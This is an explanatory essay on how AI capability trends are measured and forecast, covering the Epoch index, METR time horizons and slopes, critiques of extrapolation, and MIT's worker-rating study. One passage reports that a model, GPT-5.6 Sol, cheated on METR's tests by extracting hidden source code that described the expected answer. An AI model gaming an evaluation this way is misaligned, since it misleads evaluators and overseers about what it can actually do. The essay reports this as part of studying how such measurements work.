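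Models can also perform very differently on different tests, which a single overall score doesn't show. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index score of 142 gets 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems. In Lee's analysis, Astra's overall score of 166 combined 170 for mathematics with 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering, so a buyer who chose Astra for programming because it led the general index would have picked the weaker of the two. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

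Like the index, scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test made of work assignments from many occupations, have risen roughly in a straight line.

### How well the curves extrapolate

If averages are steadier than their parts, they should also be easier to forecast. An early test supports this, at least for small models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to forecast the results of one with 6.9 billion. They first predicted the larger model's loss from its training compute, then its average error rate on 17 tasks from its loss, using the formula:

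average error = ε − k · exp(−γ · loss)

The researchers fitted the constants ε, k and γ to results from the smaller models. They repeated the exercise with three sets of training text. Their forecasts of the average error rate were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of its actual value. Forecasts for four single tasks were off by 2% to 82%. The largest errors were on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

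Averages are easier to forecast than single tasks because errors in opposite directions cancel. If forecasts for 17 similar tasks each missed by about 20%, independently, the average would typically miss by about 5%. The 0.05% error was therefore probably partly luck. The result was also fragile, since the error rose to 10.64% when the researchers left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit.

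The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model of 154 million parameters scored ten points above chance. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it excludes many tasks on which small models have made no visible progress, and a later jump on those tasks would be the hardest to foresee. They report that adding tasks with scores near chance did not invalidate their results.

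Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks one by one. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores changed direction, fluctuated too much to forecast, showed no trend, rose abruptly or fell as models improved. The 39% is not a general rate, because it depends on the models studied. A task that is too hard for every model in a study will show no trend, even if larger models might improve on it.

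The same task can also behave differently in two experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found clear differences on three. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, one study showed no trend because its models' losses were too similar.

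Forecasts for single tasks don't seem to have become reliable since then. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the record as mixed. It also reports that loss is a good guide to capability as long as the training text stays the same. This is more useful to a developer scaling up a fixed training recipe than to an outsider comparing models from different companies, which train on different text.

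Broad trends can change pace too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If it has risen 14 points a year since then, it rose a little over 7 a year before, and a forecaster who extended the earlier trend for two years would have been about 13 points too low. Averaging smooths out the irregularities of single tasks, but a new method that improves many tasks at once can still make a forecast wrong.

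A correct forecast of the index may also be of little use for predicting how AI will perform on work outside the benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete, some of them based on the index, with OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company. From June to October, the length of research task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results had predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, but a benchmark average cannot replace this kind of comparison.

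### Which task comes next

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that a model's average accuracy reveals little about where the model fails. The same is true of a forecast average. Item response theory could in principle provide this information by ranking the unsolved tasks by difficulty, but it requires some successes. If every model fails a task on every attempt, the results show that the task is hard, but not whether it is slightly or far beyond the best model's reach. Repeated attempts help because even rare successes let researchers estimate a task's difficulty.

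Without that information, even a perfect forecast of the average leaves many possibilities for which tasks will be solved next. Suppose a model has solved 60 of the 100 tasks on the spread benchmark, and a forecaster correctly predicts that the next model will solve those and ten more. About 850 million different sets of ten tasks would fit the forecast. A firm waiting for one particular task among the remaining 40 would know only that the task has a one-in-four chance of being in the next ten.

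## How success falls with task length, and why the slope matters

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. This measure works even for tasks that every model fails, which item response theory can't rank, so a forecaster can estimate roughly when models will start to solve them. How long models then take to become reliable depends partly on the slope, which is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

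### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four files takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data into another format takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

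METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, timed them on most of the tasks, and paid bonuses for success and speed. Its own staff did the shortest tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The researchers estimated the length when they had no usable time.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. On tasks with a continuous score, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance, so a model that made partial progress on one of the hardest tasks usually received no credit.

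For each model, they fitted a logistic curve. With logarithms to base ten, it is:

success rate = σ(s · (log₁₀ H − log₁₀ t))

Here t is the task's length, H is the model's time horizon, and s is the slope, which is how much the log-odds of success fall when tasks become ten times longer. When t equals H, the success rate is 50%. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of task length in place of an estimated difficulty. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that the family doesn't dominate the fit.

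The last step is to plot the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line, which means the fitted horizon doubles at regular intervals. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended, and that models typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

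### Horizons and doubling times

In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 five hours and twenty minutes. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is from just under three hours to just over twelve.

On METR's expanded task suite, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures depend on the choice of tasks as well as the models. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The expanded suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them.

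In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat and overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The longest horizon at the time, that of Claude Opus 4.6, was corrected to 11 hours and 59 minutes.

Since adding Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, METR has warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its task suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so there is little evidence on where the strongest models start to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

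Cheating can also distort the results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts that exploited faults in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

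### What the slope determines

Consider all tasks of one fixed length. As on the S-curves for whole benchmarks, going from 10% to 90% success takes a gain of about 4.39 log-odds. If the horizon grows by g powers of ten a year, log-odds on those tasks rise by s · g a year. Therefore:

years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (s · g)

The formula doesn't include task length, so if the slope and the growth rate stay constant, success rates on ten-minute and ten-hour tasks take equally long to rise from 10% to 90%, though the rise starts later for the ten-hour tasks.

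A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, so g is 0.90. With a slope of 1.08, the transition takes about 4.5 years. But a slope that low may come from fitting one curve to many models. Suppose two models each have a slope of 2, with horizons of one hour and 100 hours. On one-hour tasks, they succeed 50% and 98% of the time, an average of 74%. On 100-hour tasks, the average is 26%. The log-odds of the average success rate fall by only about 1.05 per tenfold increase in task length, roughly half the slope of either model.

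Two of a model's time horizons are enough to calculate its slope. Kwa and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The success rates differ by 1.39 log-odds and the task lengths by 0.595 powers of ten, so the slope is about 2.3 log-odds per tenfold increase in task length. The same calculation gives 1.37 for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average slope on the original suite at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, or 2.0 per tenfold increase.

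| Slope per tenfold length | Years from 10% to 90%, four-month doubling | Years from 10% to 90%, seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 (possible for a pooled curve) | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 1.37 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 2.0 (average on METR's original suite) | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 2.3 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The average slope is probably a better guide than Opus 4.6's own slope. That model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, which implies a slope of around 2. METR also fitted a single slope to all models, which predicted results on unseen task families better than any alternative it tested. Under that fit, Opus 4.6's horizons imply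 a slope of about 1.9.

If horizons keep doubling every four months, a reasonable estimate is that success on METR's software tasks of a given length will rise from 10% to 90% in about two and a half years, and from 20% to 80% in about eighteen months. This is too slow to count as a jump within a few months, but a worker could still see models go from failing at most tasks of a given length to doing them routinely within two or three years. Mertens and colleagues found a much flatter slope using workers' ratings of job tasks.

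A model's success rate on a single task can change much faster than its average for tasks of that length. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across METR's data. If length alone determined a model's chance of success, about 60% of its sets of repeated attempts at the same task would have been all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

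So the middle of METR's curve is mostly a mix of tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, rather than tasks on which it succeeds half the time. A firm that needs one particular two-hour task done may find that a new release can do it when the previous one couldn't, even though the success rate on two-hour tasks as a group takes years to rise from 10% to 90%.

#### When the curve is nearly flat

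Flatter curves also make horizons grow faster for the same gain in success rate. To double its horizon, a model has to gain 0.30 · s log-odds on tasks of a fixed length, where s is the slope. With a slope of 2, its success rate has to rise from 50% to 65%, but with a slope of 0.2, a rise from 50% to 51.5% is enough. A rise from 50% to 56% lengthens the horizon by about a third with a slope of 2 and sixteenfold with a slope of 0.2.

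A short doubling time is therefore not evidence of abrupt progress unless the slope is also known. Success on any given task improves by 1.8 log-odds a year whether the horizon doubles every month with a slope of 0.5 or every four months with a slope of 2. The monthly doubling would look far more dramatic on a chart of horizons, but users would see their tasks become reliable at the same speed in both cases.

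### Horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR applied the method to benchmarks outside its own suite. Those covering science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH and a mock AIME exam) and programming (LiveCodeBench) gave horizons of 50 to somewhat over 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's own software tasks fell in the middle of this group.

On OSWorld and WebArena, where a model operates a computer desktop or websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the short horizon may partly reflect poor tools. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, though METR had to use a different method to estimate it. None of the domains showed growth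 clearly slower than exponential.

Some benchmarks had no usable relationship between length and success. METR excluded a benchmark if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling, or about 0.83 per tenfold increase. The pooled slope of 1.08 is not far above this cutoff.

Video understanding was the clearest case where task length poorly predicted success. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the comparison. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question, and found little or no effect of length even after accounting for relevance. Answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps.

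Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive ones. On the hardest GPQA questions, length predicted success for weaker models but not for those scoring near the maximum.

These comparisons are rougher than METR's main results, partly because many of the benchmarks had no measured human times. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, which can change the trend. When METR tested this assumption on LiveCodeBench, the assumption overstated how fast horizons were growing because that benchmark has a steeper slope than METR's suite.

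The comparison does not include legal or medical work. Kwa and colleagues expect horizons in law to differ from those in software, and METR notes that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. A doubling time for software tasks is therefore weak evidence about when models will be able to handle a legal file or a patient's care.

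### Whether the trend can be extended

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, falls on June 6, 2025. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

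That comparison favours the S-curve for reasons unrelated to how well it predicts future horizons. The S-curve has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, which depend mostly on the few longest horizons. METR instead fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

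Later results have ruled out this particular curve. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which here is June 6, 2025. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, released a few weeks before and after that date, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the suite that Ge and colleagues used, which implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of almost five hours on the same suite. On February 20, 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon of 12 hours is at least three times the ceiling.

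Ge and colleagues also offer a more flexible explanation that these results don't refute. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. When one levels off, the other can keep the product rising, so growth looks exponential as long as new methods keep arriving. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to do so in June 2026. METR's 228-task suite is poorly suited to detecting the predicted slowdown because its measurements are already unreliable above 16 hours.

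Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reaches a broader version of the same conclusion. Moss fitted four models of how ability grows to METR's results: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), two curves that can accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well. With the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months and reaches one month of human work in September 2028. One of the accelerating curves reaches it in November 2027, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches it. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the dates predicted by the straight line and the faster accelerating curve are more than two and a half years apart.

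Kwa replied that the alternatives would probably fit less well with data going back to 2019. Moss then added the earlier models and found that the curves still fit about equally well, although no smooth curve fit an apparent change of pace in 2024 well. The evidence for rapid growth up to now is therefore strong, but a forecast several years ahead depends mainly on the curve the forecaster assumes.

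Moss also disputes the slope. METR gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, but Moss's model gives 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. With a 50% horizon of about an hour, the slope between the two horizons would be only 0.7, and success would fall much more gradually as tasks get longer. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, answered that METR's curve already reflects this variation because it is fitted to all the tasks at each length. Barry's statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's result comes partly from errors in the estimated task times, which look like differences in difficulty.

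METR's later checks support its side of this argument. One method tracks the success rate among tasks of similar length, without assuming a particular curve. It gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of just over an hour, close to the standard result.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether a tenfold increase in the horizon means the same thing everywhere on the scale. They allowed the relation between task length and difficulty to be nonlinear, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Between two and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot, as it does across the whole scale when the success curve is flat.

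Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted unseen results better than METR's approach, mainly for GPT-4-era models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. But they see no reason to expect the relation between task length and difficulty to stay roughly straight for tasks longer than METR's current ones. If it flattens again, horizons could rise sharply with little change in what models can do.

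#### METR's own limits

METR itself warned in a January 2026 note that readers overstate the precision of its horizons. Kwa, who wrote the note, could not say whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was three and a half hours or six and a half. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, for example, cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven.

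Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, because errors in individual horizons matter much less than errors in the growth rate. In an example from the original paper, halving every horizon delays the forecast date for month-long tasks by about seven months, while doubling the doubling time delays it by almost five years. This argument is weaker for the recent acceleration, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. A consistent error in those estimates could make growth since 2024 look faster or slower than it was.

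A long horizon also doesn't mean that people can delegate every shorter task. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. With a slope of 2, a model's 98% horizon is about one ninetieth of its 50% horizon, or eight minutes for a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon. That figure relies on the part of the curve with the least evidence behind it. To measure a 99% horizon directly, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

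METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others, and each kind lowered success by about eight percentage points. The average task had 3.2 of them, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, but no task had more than eight kinds. In a small test on real problems from METR's software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results matched the contractors' times better than the staff's, so a horizon of eight hours may correspond to much less than a day's work for someone who knows the job.

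Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

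## What 60,000 worker ratings of job tasks show

METR's slope comes mostly from software tasks that a computer can grade. Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech estimated the same slope for a much wider range of work by asking workers to grade AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer, and the researchers concluded that AI is taking on text-based work gradually, like a rising tide, rather than abruptly, like crashing waves. But the small decline has several possible explanations, some of which allow for abrupt gains.

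### From job descriptions to ratings

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Its 18,786 tasks range from scheduling shifts to preparing restaurant checks. Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4 select the tasks where a text-only language model could cut a worker's time by more than 10%, which left 11,768. GPT-5 then wrote six scenarios for each task, each up to about 150 words long. It also checked that each scenario covered a meaningful part of the original task, that a model could respond in text alone, and that the prompt contained all the necessary information, so the study covers only self-contained tasks.

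In one scenario, a worker has to prepare three separate checks for a restaurant table after the payment system has gone down, which takes about five minutes. The task in a four-hour scenario is to make a slide presentation on a software project that is running late. In one that takes a week, a manufacturer with 1,200 employees wants a nine-month leadership programme on a budget of $150,000.

The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 scenarios from 6,648 tasks. It tests 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5. Each model ran at its default settings and wrote answers of at most 700 words.

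The researchers used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit raters in the United States with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation. They didn't tell the raters that the answers came from AI. Each rater confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative of the task, estimated how long a person would need to complete it, and scored answers from five models as a manager might. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the answer isn't useful, and scores of 4 to 6 mean it needs editing. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 means it is of average quality, and a 9 means it is superior. The researchers counted scores of 7 or more as successes.

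In the restaurant scenario, a $12 dish, half price before 6 p.m., was split between two checks, so each should have shown $3. A good answer got this right, while a poor one charged $6 on both checks.

### Success by length, size and date

Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These figures include small and outdated models, so they understate what the leading models could do.

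*Rising Tides*, a Substack post that a self-described layperson drafted with AI assistance, objects that "minimally sufficient" is a low standard. An engineer who has to verify every calculation may save little time even if most need no edits. This is a fair objection to treating the 60% as a measure of time saved, but it matters less for the finding about task length, because about five in six successful answers also scored at least 8. In the study's April 2026 version, the slope was about the same with a minimum score of 8 and flatter with a minimum of 9.

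In the July version, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 when tasks become ten times longer, so a 60% success rate drops to 53%. It would drop to 34% with the pooled slope of 1.08 that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data, and to 17% with the slope of 2 that is typical of a single model in METR's tests.

Newer models did better on tasks of every length, while larger models had their biggest advantage on short ones. In the April version's fitted curves, models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by about 11 percentage points on five-minute tasks and six points on tasks that take a 40-hour week. Models released in 2025 beat older ones by seven points on the short tasks and nine on the long ones, which is about the same gain in log-odds. The researchers suggest that size may help less on long tasks because combining many steps also takes additional training.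 The comparison by size is partly guesswork, since developers haven't disclosed the size of many leading models.

Among leading models, success on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. *How will AI automation hit*, Murray's MIT Sloan account of the study, reports that the failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

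### What changed between April and July

The April version had fewer than a third as many ratings. The table shows the main differences, with the change in log-odds for each tenfold increase in task length.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Change in log-odds, all tasks | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Legal: ratings | 250 | 600 |
| Legal: success rate | 46.8% | 49.8% |
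| Legal: change in log-odds (standard error) | −0.04 (0.32) | +0.07 (0.20) |
| Healthcare practitioners: ratings | 1,395 | 5,235 |
| Healthcare practitioners: success rate | 65.9% | 64.9% |
| Healthcare practitioners: change in log-odds | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Projected success on most text-based tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The flatter overall slope probably reflects a change in the survey rather than in AI. Raters saw the models' answers in a fixed order until February 4, 2026, and in random order after that. In the July data, the slope is 0.36 for ratings with a fixed order and 0.24 for those with a random order. Between the two versions, the share of ratings with a random order grew from a quarter to almost four fifths. That change alone is enough to lower the overall slope from 0.31 to 0.27. The newer figure deserves more weight because random order is the better method.

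The projections barely changed from April to July. At the pace estimated in July, a success rate of 88% to 97% in 2030 implies 83% to 96% in 2029, close to the April forecast for that year.

Estimates of the time horizon changed much more. In April, the researchers estimated that leading models in mid-2024 had a 50% horizon of three to four hours. In the July results, the estimated success rate was about 60% on tasks of an hour and a half. Given the slope for leading models, that implies a 50% horizon of roughly 30 hours for the same period, even though the estimated success rate was only about six points higher than in April. When the curve is flat, a small change in success rate moves the horizon a lot, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

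### Ten years from failure to success

For leading models in the July data, the log-odds of success rise by 0.411 a year. At that pace, going from 10% to 90% success takes about 10.7 years. Combining the overall slope of 0.27 with the leading models' rate of horizon growth gives about 12 years, but the 10.7-year estimate is more consistent because it uses leading models throughout. The same calculation gave two and a half years for METR's software tasks.

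The slope also determines how much the transitions for short and long tasks overlap. In the MIT data, leading models would reach any given success rate on 24-hour tasks about 22 months after reaching it on five-minute tasks. The transition itself takes more than ten years, so tasks of all lengths are partway through it at the same time. With METR's slope of 2 and a horizon that doubles every four months, the delay is 33 months and the transition takes 29, so the five-minute tasks have largely finished before the 24-hour tasks begin. When task length alone determines difficulty, the first pattern is a rising tide and the second is a crashing wave.

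MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), the group's announcement of the April version, contrasts the study's findings with METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. But no group of tasks in the MIT study went through that whole transition. Most of the success rates observed in the April version were between 40% and 70%, and the estimate of 10.7 years extrapolates the trend above and below that range.

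The 2030 projection relies on the same extension. It assumes that log-odds keep rising at the pace of mid-2024 to mid-2025, and that the logistic curve holds near 100%, where there is little evidence. Mertens and colleagues regard it as an upper bound because rising costs, hardware limits and slower progress in algorithms could all reduce the pace. The projection would be too low if progress sped up. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so the forecast extends a little over a year of data by more than four years. The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising at the same pace since then, which offers some support for assuming steady progress, though only on benchmarks.

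Very high reliability would take longer. If success on 90-minute tasks was just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, it would reach 99% around 2034 at the same pace. For work in which one error in twenty is too many, the date when models reach 95% may matter less than the about four years they would then take to reach 99%.

Workers who are hard to survey may also have jobs that are hard to automate, which would make the study's success rates too high. Even a correct forecast of success rates wouldn't show how much work AI will take over, because companies would also have to supply the information that the prompts provided, which may be scattered or confidential, and decide that the change is worth the cost. Mertens told Murray that many jobs include tasks that language models can't do, and that he expects people and AI to divide the work.

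### How much the legal and medical ratings settle

Legal tasks had a success rate of 49.8% in July, ten points below the average for all occupations. Their log-odds of success rose by 0.07 for every tenfold increase in task length (standard error 0.20, 95% interval −0.32 to 0.46). If half of the answers to a set of legal tasks are acceptable, that interval implies that between 42% and 61% would be acceptable on tasks ten times longer. The estimate is precise enough to reject a slope as steep as METR's for these scenarios, but not to show that legal tasks differ from the rest of the study.

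The 600 legal ratings also can't show which models are better at legal work or how fast models are improving, because there are only about 15 ratings per model. Even the 49.8% is uncertain by at least four percentage points in either direction, and probably by more, because each rater scored five answers to the same scenario and a strict rater could lower all five scores.

Healthcare practitioners supplied 5,235 ratings. The success rate was 64.9%, and the log-odds of success fell by 0.06 for every tenfold increase in task length. Sampling error is a minor problem with this many ratings. The success rate is harder to interpret, because O*NET groups doctors, nurses, pharmacists and many technicians together, and the study includes only the parts of their work that fit into a short written scenario. A score of 7 shows that someone in the occupation would accept the text, but not that a patient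 would have done well. A prompt that already contains every relevant fact also can't test whether a model would have asked for a missing one.

The higher score in healthcare isn't evidence that AI is closer to replacing doctors than lawyers, because each group of raters judged different scenarios by its own standards. Tests built on full legal assignments, with longer documents and stricter grading, are a better guide to how well AI does legal work.

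### Why the curve is flatter than METR's

Comparing slopes of 0.27 and 1.08 understates the gap for individual models. Pooling flattens METR's curve because its models differ so widely. The models in the MIT study differ much less relative to the spread of tasks, and Mertens and colleagues reported in April that curves for single models weren't systematically steeper than the pooled one. The curve for a typical model in METR's tests is therefore about seven times as steep as the curve for one in the MIT study.

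Very short tasks don't explain the gap. METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, which nearly every model can do, while few of the MIT tasks take under ten minutes. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *How to game the METR plot* ran a similar check by fitting a straight line to the success rates. Average success fell by 7.2 percentage points for every doubling of task length with the shortest tasks included, and by 7.6 points without them. In the April version of the MIT study, a tenfold increase in length lowered success by about seven points.

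Errors in the raters' time estimates could also flatten the curve by mixing short and long tasks together. *Rising Tides* questions some of the estimates, including the week for designing a leadership programme, which it considers much too generous. Mertens and colleagues tested this explanation by starting with a slope of 1.08 and adding random errors to the reported durations. The slope fell to 0.27 only when half of the estimates were wrong by a factor of 5.5 or more, so that a one-hour task might appear as 11 minutes or five and a half hours. The researchers consider this implausible. The simulation doesn't cover systematic errors, such as raters overestimating the length of tasks that merely look complicated.

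The subject matter isn't a good explanation either. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations are the closest to METR's, and in the April version their slope was 0.25 (standard error 0.09). If software work were enough to produce a steep curve, these tasks should have had one. The remaining explanations are the form of the tasks and the way people graded them.

#### Short prompts and short answers

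Mertens and colleagues offer a theoretical account of the slope that suggests how the form of the tasks could matter. In this account, a task that takes a person time T has N critical steps, and a single fatal error on any of them makes the answer unacceptable:

N = N₀ · T^γ

N₀ is a constant, and γ describes how quickly the number of steps grows as tasks get longer. The number of steps a model can complete before a fatal error varies between attempts, with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale. The slope is then γ/σ. The researchers present this as one possible interpretation, and their estimates don't depend on it.

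If the number of critical steps grows in proportion to time in METR's tasks, so that γ is 1, and σ is the same in both studies, then a slope a quarter as steep means that γ is 0.25 in the MIT tasks. An MIT task that takes ten times as long as another would then have only 1.8 times as many critical steps.

The limits on prompts and answers make this plausible. A training specialist might spend most of a week on a leadership programme, interviewing managers, talking to the union and revising drafts. The model only had to describe a programme in 700 words, roughly as much writing as for a half-hour task. The instructions for creating scenarios also required that a good answer fit on three pages. METR's longer tasks often require working code, though, and an early mistake can ruin all the later work.

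The screening may have had a similar effect. Long tasks often depend on files, software or repeated conversations with other people, and the study excluded such tasks unless GPT-5 could condense them into a self-contained scenario. Condensing a task removes many chances for error. If this is the main reason for the flat curve, the result applies to brief written answers but not to the full jobs that the time estimates describe.

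#### Noise and leniency in the ratings

Random rating errors flatten a curve because they turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures. If raters reverse the correct verdict at rate e, and p is the true success rate, then:

observed success rate = e + (1 − 2e) · p

At the midpoint of the curve, this multiplies the slope by 1 − 2e. To reduce the slope from 1.08 to 0.27, e would have to be 0.375, meaning raters would get more than a third of their verdicts wrong.

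The observed success rates are too high for e to be 0.375. At that value, observed success could not exceed 62.5%, even if every answer were good. Leading models exceeded 70% on 90-minute tasks in 2025, and the April estimate for five-minute tasks was 79%. The 79% estimate limits e to about 0.21, and correcting for errors at that rate would raise the slope only to about 0.5.

Raters could also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose they accept 40% of bad answers and reject 20% of good ones. An observed success rate of 60% would then correspond to a true rate of 50%, and the true slope would be about 0.65. Errors at these rates would explain around half the gap with METR's pooled slope and make the models look better than they are.

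The appendices don't include a direct measure of rating noise, such as how often two raters agree, because usually only one person rated each scenario. The closest check compares raters who passed every attention check in the survey with those who failed one. The second group supplied about 41% of the ratings, and the slope was the same in both groups. This is evidence against carelessness as an explanation, but an attentive rater can still misjudge an answer.

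A more serious possibility is that raters are more lenient with longer tasks. *Rising Tides* suggests they may have been tired or charitable. Longer tasks may also be harder to judge. A rater can easily check whether two restaurant bills add up, but a leadership programme can read well and still fail when a company tries it.

This kind of leniency would have to be substantial to explain the whole gap. If the true slope were 1.08, success would fall from 60% to 34% on tasks ten times longer and to 15% on tasks a hundred times longer. The observed slope gives 53% and 47%. If raters made no mistakes on the shortest tasks, they would have to accept about 30% of the bad answers on the tenfold longer tasks and 37% on the hundredfold longer ones. Rates that high are possible when the only evidence is a 700-word description of a week's work.

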